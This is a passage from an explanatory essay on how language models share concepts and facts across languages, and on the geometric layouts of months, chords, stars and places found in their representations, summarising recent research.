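Without bilingual text, the smaller model lost more than two thirds of its score in the first group, while the larger one lost 1.6 points out of 24. When the prompt included five example translations, the larger model lost somewhat more, falling from 30.4 to 25.9. Briakou and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of weak signals.

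In the bottom row, the larger model trained only on English scored 17.3 at translating French, which it shouldn't be able to do at all. The filters evidently let some French through, and the similarity between French and English words probably helped too. If the filters missed whole passages of French, they probably missed some translations as well.

That makes the second group more informative, since most of its languages use other alphabets. Adding single-language text to the English raised this group's score from 4.7 to 11.9, and also adding the bilingual passages and translations raised it only to 13.0. For this model, most of the ability to read Russian or Korean came with ordinary text in those languages. Undetected translations could account for part of it, and 11.9 is still a low score.

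More recent work on translated text used larger collections but doesn't isolate the effect of the translations. In *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) further trained existing eight-billion-parameter models on about 500 languages, with and without translations. The versions trained with translations generally did better, especially at translating and in languages with little text. But they were also trained on more tokens (671 billion, against 419 billion), and the original models had already been trained on a large part of the web.

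The evidence suggests that models can roughly match languages without parallel data, and the larger of the models tested did this better. Precise translation benefits greatly from a very small amount of translated text, which almost every commercial model has in its training data.

### Changing the concept without changing the language

A model could translate well between French and English by keeping a separate vocabulary for each language and a table of links between them. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it does this or stores what the languages share only once.

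In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues ran a model on two prompts, copied part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and observed how the output changed, a method called activation patching. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from Meta. One prompt asked the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Each prompt began with five examples of the same kind of translation.

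They first copied the activity at the end of the book prompt, where the model is about to answer, into the same place in the lemon prompt, and the result depended on the layer.

| Layer copied | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle rows, only the language has changed, not the concept, so the model determines the language of its answer several layers before it determines the concept.

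Dumas and colleagues copied activity from the position of the word "book" itself, at a given layer and all later ones, to change the concept but not the language. When they started at an early enough layer, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book", which was not the correct answer to either prompt.

This still doesn't rule out separate vocabularies. The copied activity could stand for the German word *Buch*, and the model could then translate from German to Chinese instead of from French. The next experiment tested that possibility. Suppose that the activity for a word is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language:

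activity(word) = concept + language

The average over k languages is then

average = concept + average of the k language parts

and the concept comes through unchanged. If a model has no common concept part, an average of five languages should be a muddle that it can't translate. Dumas and colleagues averaged the activity for "book" over German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian and put the result into the lemon prompt. The model became more likely to produce the right Chinese word than with activity from one language. Averaging over different prompts with the same two languages brought no such improvement, so the gain came from mixing languages and not just from smoothing out noise.

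The same thing happened in five other models, including one with 70 billion parameters. The averaged activity also worked in a different task. With it inserted into a prompt asking for a dictionary definition, Llama 2 wrote definitions about as good as those it gave for the word itself.

Another possible explanation is that a model has a separate code for each language and might still pick out the strongest one from an average. That would explain why averaging does little harm, but would less easily explain why it helps, so a concept part shared across languages is the simpler explanation.

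The result covers simple nouns. Dumas and colleagues note that they didn't test words tied to one language, such as *Waldeinsamkeit*, German for the feeling of being alone in the woods, or words whose boundaries differ between languages, such as "blue" and its two Russian counterparts, where a common concept would have to be more complicated. The common part may also lean towards English. Chris Wendler and colleagues had earlier found that Llama 2's answer, read out halfway through the network, tends to be an English word even when the model is translating between two other languages. Llama 2 also learned from web text, so translated pages may have helped create the common part.

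### Facts learned in one language and asked in another

A model could have one concept of a lemon and still store its facts about lemons separately for each language. Dumas and colleagues cite work by Constanza Fierro and colleagues, who found that large parts of factual recall in models don't depend on the language. If so, a model that learns a fact from German text should be able to state it in Japanese.

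*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 384 questions based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of twelve languages. German Wikipedia, for example, has an article on Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German. Each question was translated into the other eleven languages. A model may still have seen the fact in a language that lacks the article, but the fact is much rarer there.

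The test has two scores. Overall success is the share of cases in which a model answers correctly in both the original language and another. The transfer score is how often the model answers correctly in the other language when it got the question right in the original.

| Model | Overall success | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% |
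| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6% | 77.0% |

The last row comes from *ECLeKTic* (Goldman and Shaham, 2025), a post published on Google's research blog two months after the paper. Its example is an inscription from Java. When asked in Indonesian, a model correctly dates the inscription to 1269, but it gives much less information when asked in German or Chinese.

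A transfer score of 67% seems to mean that a third of the facts failed to cross. Part of that shortfall can be luck, because models often get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Suppose that a model shares everything, so that its chance of answering a question correctly is the same number s in every language. It then gets the question right in the original language with probability s, and in both languages with probability s². The transfer score is the average of s² divided by the average of s. If s varies evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, this is

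(1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

So a model that shared its facts perfectly between languages could score 67%, as GPT-4o did. We can't tell from the score alone whether GPT-4o shares its facts perfectly, because nobody knows how its chances were distributed.

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, proposed a measure that avoids this problem. They asked each question ten times in each language and fitted a line through the origin:

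success rate in the other language = m × success rate in the original language

A slope m of 1 means perfect transfer. OpenAI's two open models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, had transfer scores of 53.5% and 61%, but both had a slope of about 0.82. The larger model gave more reliable answers but was no better at transferring them between languages.

Bajpai and colleagues applied the measure to 20 models, the newest from 2026. On mathematical word problems, the median slope was 0.90 for an older group and 0.97 for a newer one. On multiple-choice exam questions, it rose from 0.75 to 0.93, though some of the newer models may have been trained on the test questions. There was no such improvement on ECLeKTic, where they describe progress as stalled. Gemini 3 Flash had the best transfer overall. Several companies have released stronger models since, so these results may be out of date.

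Skills such as arithmetic transfer almost completely between languages, but obscure facts do not. This fits how often each appears in text, and in how many languages. Arithmetic appears in every language, so training favors one method that works in all of them. A fact about one German voice actor appears rarely, and almost always in German, so training does little to make it available in Japanese.

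### Names in different scripts

Transfer also depends heavily on the writing system. Goldman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer scores ranged from 23.5% (Portuguese to Japanese) to 100% (German to Indonesian). Indonesian isn't related to German, but both use the Latin alphabet. Across their 20 models, Bajpai and colleagues found an average slope of 0.79 between languages with the same script and 0.62 between languages with different scripts. The script made almost no difference on the mathematical problems or the exam questions.

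A likely reason is that questions about obscure facts depend on names. "Tobias Meister" is the same string in German and Indonesian, but Japanese uses a different string that the model may never have seen. If the model doesn't recognize the name, it can't retrieve the fact. The script would matter much less if the model had a concept of Meister that didn't depend on spelling, as it seems to have for lemons, which, unlike Meister, come up constantly in every language.

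This is more a problem of matching than of understanding. When Goldman and colleagues put the relevant Wikipedia text into the prompt in its original language, Gemini 2.0 Flash's overall success rose from 34.5% to 94.3%. The model could read a fact in Hindi and state it in French. Smaller hints helped less. Telling the model to use what it knew from other languages made almost no difference (35.3%). Naming the language raised the score to 41.4%, and adding the article's title raised it to 47.4%.

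### Facts that are stored but hard to reach

If a hint is enough to make a model produce a fact, the fact must already have been in the model. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, looked for such facts by asking models to reason in another language before answering. In one example, a model answers incorrectly when it reasons in English but correctly when it reasons in Japanese.

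| How the model answers | Gain on ECLeKTic, in points | Gain on widely covered facts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons in the language of the question | 6 | 7 |
| Reasons in English | 9 | 12 |
| Considers where the fact comes from, then chooses a language | 15 | 16 |

The gains are relative to a direct answer. Reasoning helps by itself, but changing the language helps more and takes about the same amount of computing. The model did slightly better when it chose the language itself (53.1%) than when Diskind and colleagues told it which language the article was in (51.0%).

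The last column is the more surprising one. It comes from the CLIKE test, which uses facts about subjects with Wikipedia articles in all the languages tested. A model would have had a chance to learn these facts in the language of the question, yet it often retrieved them more easily through another language. If the model stored each fact once and could retrieve it equally well from every language, changing the language shouldn't help this much.

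The idea that a model stores each fact about the world once therefore needs some refinement. An obscure German fact may well have only one entry, because it appeared only in German training text, but the model often fails to retrieve it when asked in Japanese. A famous fact is available in every language, but it could be stored in one shared entry or in twelve separate ones, and correct answers don't show which. A better test would be to change the fact inside the model through one language and see whether the answer also changes in the others. Researchers have tried this, but Goldman and colleagues caution that the editing methods are still far from perfect.

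As with the lists of cities, a dictionary entry is worth storing only if it is used often enough, and an entry for a name that rarely appears in Japanese saves almost nothing. A model can therefore share common concepts and general methods across languages while its rarer facts stay tied to the language they came from.

The language of a question can matter even when a model doesn't have to remember anything. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. They chose facts more recent than the models' training data, so the answers had to come from the articles. When the English article lacked the fact, the commercial models found it in the other article about equally well whichever language the question was in. Three small open models did 12 to 18 points better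 when the question was in the same language as the article with the answer.

Ki and colleagues then altered the English article so that the two articles contradicted each other, for example on a date or a name. The models' answers tended to follow the article in the language of the question. Given the same two articles, a model could give one date when asked in Korean and another when asked in English.

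## Calendars, chords and stars recovered from word counts

Facts about places and dates constrain one another. For example, anyone who knows the distances between cities can draw a map of them, whatever language the names are in. Researchers have found layouts like this inside language models, and simple counts of which words occur together explain much of their shape.

### A map and a timeline inside Llama 2

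The idea that text encodes geography predates today's language models. In *Language encodes geographical information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) measured how similar the contexts were in which newspaper articles mentioned the 50 largest US cities, then placed cities with similar contexts close together. The resulting positions correlated with the cities' real longitudes and latitudes.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for maps inside Llama 2 on a much larger scale. They trained linear probes, which are weighted sums, to predict a position or a date from the model's activity at the last token of each name. The table gives results for the largest version of the model, as the share of variation in position or date that the probes explained for names left out of their training.

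| Names | Number | Predicted | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Position | 91.1% |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Position | 86.4% |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Position | 35.9% |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 83.5% |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 88.5% |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 74.6% |

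Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the map might still be in the probe and not in the model. If Llama 2 recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn where each country lies from the true coordinates used to train it, and put every town at the centre of its country. To check this, they trained probes with one whole country left out. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the average error for the missing country rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the country in the right direction but at the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own layout, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude.

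Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the test on the same places with static word embeddings, in which a word has the same numbers in every context, and averaged them over the words in each name. These averages explained about half of the variation in position. The smallest Llama 2 explained 88%, but most of its advantage came from getting the country right. A predictor that knew only the country of each place, and always answered with that country's average position, would explain 96%. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama 2 and 0.06 for one set of static embeddings. With a whole continent left out, every method did worse than a constant guess at the average position. (Larger models might do better on this test.)

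Some of the clues to longitude in the static embeddings are spelling conventions. The names of places further east had embeddings closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of places further west were closer to "UCLA" and "Purdue". The British spellings help a program estimate a town's longitude, even though changing them would not change where the town is.

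### Four seasons on a circle

Why do counts of neighbouring words produce layouts at all? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical answer. It starts from r, the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence in the PMI. They convert it to a score that runs from −2 to 2:

M = 2 × (r − 1) / (r + 1)

For ratios not too far from 1, this is close to the PMI measured in nats. Common methods for making word embeddings roughly amount to choosing a list of numbers for each word so that the dot product of two words' lists (found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results) is as close as possible to that pair's score.

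In an invented example with four seasons, each season scores 1 with itself, 0.2 with adjacent seasons and −0.4 with the opposite one. These scores correspond to 3, 1.22 and 0.67 times the chance rate.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Spring | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Summer | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

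Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, because a score depends only on how far apart two seasons are. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. Moving every season forward by one leaves the table unchanged, just as moving every name one place clockwise left the ring road's distances unchanged.

To find the embeddings, we look for patterns that are only rescaled when multiplied by the table. There are four, and one assigns winter, spring, summer and autumn the values 1, 0, −1 and 0, a cosine wave sampled four times a year. Multiplying winter's row by this pattern gives 1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + (−0.4) × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = 1.4. The other rows give 0, −1.4 and 0. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 1.4, so the pattern is an eigenvector of the table and 1.4 is its eigenvalue.

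| Pattern | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine wave | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Sine wave | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.4 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

Scaling each pattern to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives one coordinate for every season. On the first two coordinates, winter is at (0.84, 0), spring at (0, 0.84), summer at (−0.84, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.84), so the seasons lie in order on a circle, a quarter turn apart. The two eigenvalues are equal by symmetry, because starting the year one season later turns the cosine wave into the sine wave. If they were unequal, the seasons would lie on an ellipse.

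The constant pattern adds 0.5 to every season, so it doesn't separate them. The alternating pattern raises winter and summer by 0.22 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. (Researchers call the corresponding shape for months a Pringle.) With all four coordinates, the dot products reproduce the table exactly. For example, the dot product for winter and spring is 0 + 0 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.2.

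The same calculation works for any number of words, n, spaced evenly around a cycle. The wave that goes around k times has the eigenvalue

λₖ = sum over all gaps d of score(d) × cos(2πkd/n)

and gives word number j a pair of coordinates, √(2λₖ/n) × cos(2πkj/n) and the same with a sine. (If n is even, the fastest wave has only one coordinate, as the alternating pattern does.) In Wikipedia, the scores for months fall off steadily as the gap grows, which gives the slowest waves the largest eigenvalues. An embedding with room for only a few numbers keeps those and discards the rest.

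Historical years have no cycle, so their waves trace an open curve instead of a loop. The theory also explains how a linear probe can recover a date even though no single coordinate of the embedding is the date. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each extra wave improves the approximation. Halving the squared error takes about twice as many coordinates for a timeline and four times as many for a map.

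Karkada and colleagues proved these results only for word embeddings, but the predicted shapes also match the internal activity of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. Other kinds of relation produce other shapes. For example, pairs of words that differ in the same yes-or-no property, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", tend to form parallelograms. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the approach to categories within categories.

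Departures from the predicted shapes reflect ambiguous words, uneven coverage in Wikipedia and tokenization. "May" lies off the circle in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, but in Gemma it lies on the circle when the prompt makes clear that it is a month. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which many Wikipedia articles cover. In Gemma, 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar representations because the model processes digits separately. The largest pattern among the US states in Gemma separates two-token names, such as "New York" and "West Virginia", from one-token names. Karkada and colleagues left that pattern out of their maps because it reflects how the tokenizer splits names. They could do so because they already knew what a map of the United States looks like.

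### Months that never meet

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on texts that name two months together. They took a table of scores for pairs of the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia and set the score for every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only as often as chance predicts. (The paper's abstract says they removed all sentences in which two months occur, but they changed the table, not the text.) Embeddings of 1,000 numbers per word still put the months on a circle in the right order.

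Their explanation is that the time of year affects many words besides the names of months. As a simplified example, suppose half of all text is about winter and half about summer. "Ski" and "December" each occur at 1.5 times their average rate in winter text and 0.5 times in summer text, and the rates for "July" are reversed. Within either kind of text, the words occur independently, and the word counts don't record which kind a text is. The season still makes "ski" and "December" occur together at (1.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 1.25 times the chance rate, and "ski" and "July" at (1.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5) / 2 = 0.75 times.

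In the full model, the time of year varies continuously and each word has a date at which it is most common. The score for two words depends only on the gap between their dates, so the symmetry of the months' table needs no separate assumption. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words. Karkada and colleagues changed 144 of the 625 million scores, which hardly affects these eigenvalues.

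In the simplified theory, an embedding with 25,000 numbers per word would reproduce every entry in the table, including the false zeros. An embedding with 1,000 numbers per word compresses the table, so it loses some detail but keeps the patterns that many words share, which are enough to recover the order of the months.

Restoring the circle of months depends on which other words are counted. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" failed, since people count things all year round. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* (2021) reports a related failure for cities. In controlled text where words occurred together uniformly, standard methods could not reconstruct a map. The paper concluded that direct co-occurrences between city names have to mirror the distances between the cities. The month experiment suggests a weaker requirement, at least for real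 text, where the positions of names can be recovered from the other words around them.

### Symmetry in Bach's chords

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the theory from cycles to other symmetries. Each symmetry has a set of patterns that take the place of the sine and cosine waves, and the text determines how strong each pattern is. The researchers then compared the predicted positions of words with the real embeddings by rotating one set to fit the other and taking the cosine of the angle between them, so 1 is perfect agreement.

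They first repeated the test on months, using 17 million words of Wikipedia. The average cosine was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the months' labels. Shuffled labels score above zero because the rotation can always partly align so few points. To separate the month of May from the verb, they kept only occurrences next to a number or another month. This left 3,129 of 19,115 occurrences and raised the average cosine from 0.90 to 0.96.

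The second test used the twelve major and twelve minor triads, which are chords of three notes. Transposition moves every note of a chord up or down by the same interval. Inversion turns the intervals upside down, which exchanges major and minor chords. If how often two chords occur together depends only on how these operations relate them, the 24 × 24 table of scores has the corresponding symmetry.

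Storan and colleagues took 24,374 chords from 371 chorales by J. S. Bach and counted how often each pair occurred within three places of each other. A symmetric table with no further structure has 300 separate numbers. Musical symmetry reduces these to 19, and those 19 still accounted for 82% of the variation in the table. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords accounted for nearly as much.

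The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords. The embeddings matched this prediction with an average cosine of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled labels. The order around each circle is the circle of fifths, in which G is between C and D. ChordBERT, a small language model for chords, had the same arrangement in one of its layers, with a cosine of 0.91.

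Both predictions take the pattern strengths from the same counts that produce the embeddings. The cosine therefore tests whether the counts are symmetrical enough for the theory to apply. It doesn't test a forecast made without seeing the data.

### The night sky in four old books

Stars allow a different test because astronomers have measured their positions. If how often two stars are mentioned together depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the predicted patterns are spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sine and cosine waves. The three that vary most slowly are the three coordinates of a point on the sphere, so plotting the stars with these three alone produces a globe.

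Most text about stars isn't organized by their position in the sky. Storan and colleagues began with 24 public-domain astronomy books and chose four in which the scores for pairs of objects were significantly correlated with how close together the objects appear. The four date from 1866 to 1912 and include *Round the Year with the Stars* and *Astronomy with an Opera-Glass*. They total only 131,000 words, but they guide the reader from one object to the next. Wikipedia text roughly 130 times as long showed no such correlation. In general text, "Algol" can also mean a programming language, "peacock" a bird and "mimosa" a plant.

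| Case | Text | Items | Average cosine | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 17 million words of Wikipedia | 12 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Chords | 371 Bach chorales | 24 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Night sky | Four astronomy books | 39 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

The median cosine for the sky was 0.68, higher than the average, so a minority of badly placed objects pulls the average down. Even this modest result is helped by the fact that Storan and colleagues chose books that agreed with the real sky, and the shuffled comparison doesn't correct for that choice. Luck alone is still an unlikely explanation, because only about one book in 24 would pass their 5% threshold by chance.

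The small amount of text may explain the weak fit. Storan and colleagues simulated books that followed the theory perfectly, and those of the same length as the real books usually did slightly worse than the real ones. Matching the sky they found in a large language model would take about 32 to 64 times as much text.

### The night sky in language models

That model's data came from Berdnikov and Liokumovich's *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026). They chose 188 objects: 85 bright stars, the 88 official constellations, and 15 others such as the Andromeda Galaxy. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences about what is nearby, such as "in star atlases X lies close to", and recorded the activity of seven open models as the models processed the sentences. They reduced each recording to its strongest patterns, usually eight, and fitted a linear formula to predict the object's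 position on the celestial sphere from those patterns. To test the formula on an object, they left that object out of the fit.

In six of the seven models, the best results accounted for 65% to 85% of the variation in position, with median errors of 12° to 21°. A random guess would be off by 90° on average, and a fist at arm's length covers about 10°. The exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, even though it gave the coordinates of over 70% of the objects to within 1° in a direct test.

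Storan and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings. The first column of figures below shows how well a linear formula fits the positions. These scores are higher than Berdnikov and Liokumovich's partly because the formula was not tested on objects left out of the fit. The second column shows how much of the similarity between objects' recordings depends on the angle between them.

| Model | Position | Similarity explained by angle |
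|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 92.8% | 58.1% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 90.5% | 49.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 90.4% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.8% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.5% | 44.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 83.6% | 23.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4% | 7.2% |

Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested whether the models' map of the stars only resembles a sphere. A flat star chart has to cut the sky somewhere, so neighbouring stars on either side of the cut end up at opposite edges. They found no trace of such a cut in the eight strongest patterns. They also found no consistent sign of the stars' distances from Earth, which a three-dimensional map would require. The layout is of the sky as people see it, where two stars can look close together although one is many times farther away.

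Storan and colleagues dispute that the shape is a sphere. In five of the seven models, the strongest patterns are mostly the three slowest spherical harmonics, and the next strongest belong to a faster group of five. In Mistral Large 2, the cosine with the faster group was 0.73, compared with 0.17 for shuffled objects. The extra patterns bend the sphere into further dimensions, much as the alternating pattern bent the circle of seasons into a saddle. The first few dimensions alone still show a sphere, so the two descriptions are compatible, but the bent sphere accounts for more of the data.

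The sky results address Gurnee and Tegmark's worry about countries better than their own test did. Their probe had thousands of numbers for each name, enough to learn where every country is. A linear formula with eight inputs can't memorise the positions of 88 constellations, so most of the arrangement must come from the model. But the formula could still be placing each star at the centre of its constellation, because Berdnikov and Liokumovich kept Rigel and Orion in the fit when they left out Betelgeuse, and the typical error is about the size of a constellation.

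It isn't clear what the models use the layout for. When the sentences were about other subjects, such as how an object got its name, the layout almost disappeared from the eight strongest patterns. Models that reason before answering can give most coordinates to within 1° when asked, far more precisely than anyone can read them from this layout.

### Real positions and musical habits

The geometry that the theory predicts appears for both the stars, whose positions don't depend on anyone writing about them, and Bach's chords, whose order comes from musical practice. The chords fit the prediction better. Neat structure inside a model therefore doesn't show that its source is independent of convention. The theory requires only a symmetry in the counts, and either a physical arrangement or a firmly established habit can produce one.

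Days of the week also form a circle in language models, although nothing in astronomy repeats every seven days. Text can even contain the layout of a fictional place. Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, recovered the layout of Middle Earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*.

The most direct way to distinguish these cases is to compare the layout with a measurement that doesn't depend on the text. Astronomers can check the positions of the stars and surveyors can check those of the cities, but Middle Earth is fictional, so nobody can survey it. The circle of chords depends on both acoustics and convention. Two notes a fifth apart have frequencies in a ratio of about 3 to 2, which is a fact of acoustics. But twelve exact fifths overshoot seven octaves by about 1.4%, so the circle closes only because people tune some or all of the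 fifths slightly narrow.

Measurement alone can't identify which regularities are social, since anyone can check that shops close on Sundays. Researchers also need texts from people who live differently. Australian texts would help separate the seasons from the calendar as explanations of the month circle, because "ski" should appear with July instead of January, while July still comes between June and August. The Islamic months would be a stricter test, because they move through all the seasons in about 33 years. If they also form a circle, the seasons can't be the reason.

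Another test would compare pairs of stars separated by the same angle, some within one constellation and some on either side of a boundary that people have drawn. If a model represents stars in the same constellation as closer together, the constellations have shaped its map. The same comparison would work for towns near a national border, and Barenholtz's results suggest that national borders matter a great deal. Barenholtz also recommends testing places whose location differs from what their names suggest. Moscow, Idaho, would be one, since most text containing "Moscow" is about Russia.

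## Whether independently trained models agree

Astronomers can check a model's map of the stars against their own measurements, but most of what text describes has no independent measurement to check against. Another way to look for world structure is to compare models that were trained separately. If world structure is what stays the same when conventions vary, then models trained on different languages, datasets or kinds of sensory input should become more alike as they improve.

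Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are already converging on a "shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. They compare photographs and sentences to these shadows, and hypothesize that models are recovering more and more of the reality that produces them.

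### Shared neighbours in pictures and captions

The embeddings of a vision model and a language model have no common scale, so Huh and colleagues compared which items had similar embeddings within each model. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they found the ten pictures with the most similar embeddings, and for its caption, the ten captions with the most similar embeddings. The score is the share of the ten pictures whose captions are also among the ten captions, averaged over all the pictures.

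Language models with a lower prediction loss agreed better with the vision models. The highest score was only about 0.16, meaning that the models shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01 for the 1,024 pictures in the test, so the agreement is real, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether the shortfall from full agreement is noise or a major difference between the models. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than those that did badly.

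An earlier experiment by Luca Moschella and colleagues bears more directly on linguistic convention. They described each text by its similarities to a set of anchor texts instead of by its raw embedding. The output of a network trained to encode English then worked as input for one trained to decode French. The method still needs a little parallel data, because the anchors have to be known pairs.

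Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Few representations are good for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. None of these reasons explains why the best representation should be a model of reality, so Huh and colleagues offer a derivation for that.

### Why the labels should drop out

The derivation concerns an idealised world that is a sequence of separate events. A camera, a microphone or a writer records every event. Each always records the same event in the same way and never records two different events alike, so each kind of data is a one-to-one relabelling of the events.

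A learner then receives pairs of records and has to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random. (This is a form of contrastive learning.) It gives each record an embedding and uses the dot product of two embeddings as its verdict. The best verdict is the logarithm of how much more often the pair occurs among the close pairs than among the random ones. Records a and b make up a close pair with probability P(a, b) and a random pair with probability P(a) P(b), so

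embedding(a) · embedding(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant = PMI(a, b) + constant

Suppose that rain and umbrellas each occur in one eighth of short stretches of time, and both occur in one sixteenth. If they were independent, they would occur together in 1/64, so their PMI is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Rain is a pattern of pixels in the camera's record, "rain" in an English writer's and *Regen* in a German writer's, but all three records contain the same frequencies. PMI depends only on frequencies, which a one-to-one relabelling doesn't change, so it is 2 bits in all three. Every learner therefore ends up with the same table of dot products, apart from the constant, and the table determines the embeddings up to a rotation or reflection.

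Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They made one set of embeddings from how often colours occur near each other in small photographs, and took another from language models' representations of colour words. In both sets, the colours were arranged roughly as they are on a standard scale of human colour perception.

### How real records break the assumptions

Russian has two words for "blue", *goluboy* and *siniy*, so the one-to-one assumption fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that each appears in 1/16 of Russian passages, never together, and the word for "sky" appears in 1/8. If *goluboy* appears with "sky" in 1/32 of passages and *siniy* in 1/256, their PMIs with "sky" are 2 bits and −1 bit. English "blue" covers both, so it appears in 1/8 of passages, and with "sky" in 9/256. Its PMI with "sky" is about 1.2 bits, which matches neither Russian figure.

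Pictures and words differ more than two languages do. Huh and colleagues mention the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no picture conveys, and the experience of a total solar eclipse, which language may not capture. They suggest that the information shared by two models' data and the capacity of each model limit how much the models can agree. As a first test, they used a language model to shorten detailed captions. The longer versions gave better agreement with vision models, as expected if shared information limits agreement.

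The derivation also requires every kind of record to include the same events equally often, although some differences don't affect PMI. If writers mention a random half of all rain, "rain" and "rain with umbrella" both become half as common and the PMI is still 2 bits. But reporting bias mostly depends on context, which can change the PMI. For example, if writers mention every umbrella on a dry day, because it is odd, but only a quarter of the umbrellas in the rain, then umbrellas occur in 5/64 of the text and umbrellas with rain in 1/64. The PMI in the text falls to about 0.7 bits, while the PMI in the camera's record is still 2.

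Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, raise further difficulties. An embedding usually has at most about 4,000 numbers, while the PMI table covers billions of items. The embeddings can reproduce the table only if a few patterns account for most of it, and Bangachev and colleagues know of no evidence that this is so. The seasonal patterns among common words hint that it may be, but on a much smaller scale. The derivation also applies to contrastive learners, whereas most language models learn by predicting the next token. It therefore shows how convergence could happen in a simpler world than ours, but experiments are needed to determine whether it happens in this one.

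### Translating between text models without pairs

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the stronger claim that two text models share enough structure for a program to translate one model's embeddings into the other's without examples of the same passage embedded by both. These models turn a whole passage into a single list of numbers, its embedding, mainly for use in search. The program received one model's embeddings of a million passages and the other's embeddings of a million different passages, but not the passages themselves.

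The vec2vec method passes both models' embeddings through a shared network. It uses discriminators, as in the alignment of word embeddings between languages. Training also penalises the network for changing an embedding when encoding and decoding it, for changing an embedding on a round trip through the other model's space, and for altering the similarities between passages during translation. For one pair of models, leaving out either of the last two penalties reduced accuracy from 91% to zero.

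A simpler method came out later the same year. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, assumed that something close to a rotation would be enough, and looked for it in four steps:

1. Sort each model's embeddings into 20 clusters of similar passages.
2. Compute how similar the clusters are to one another in each model, and search for the pairing of clusters that makes the two tables of similarities agree best.
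3. Describe every passage by its similarity to the paired clusters, and match it with the average of the 50 passages in the other model that have the most similar descriptions.
4. Compute the rotation that best fits these matches, then match and fit again, many times over.

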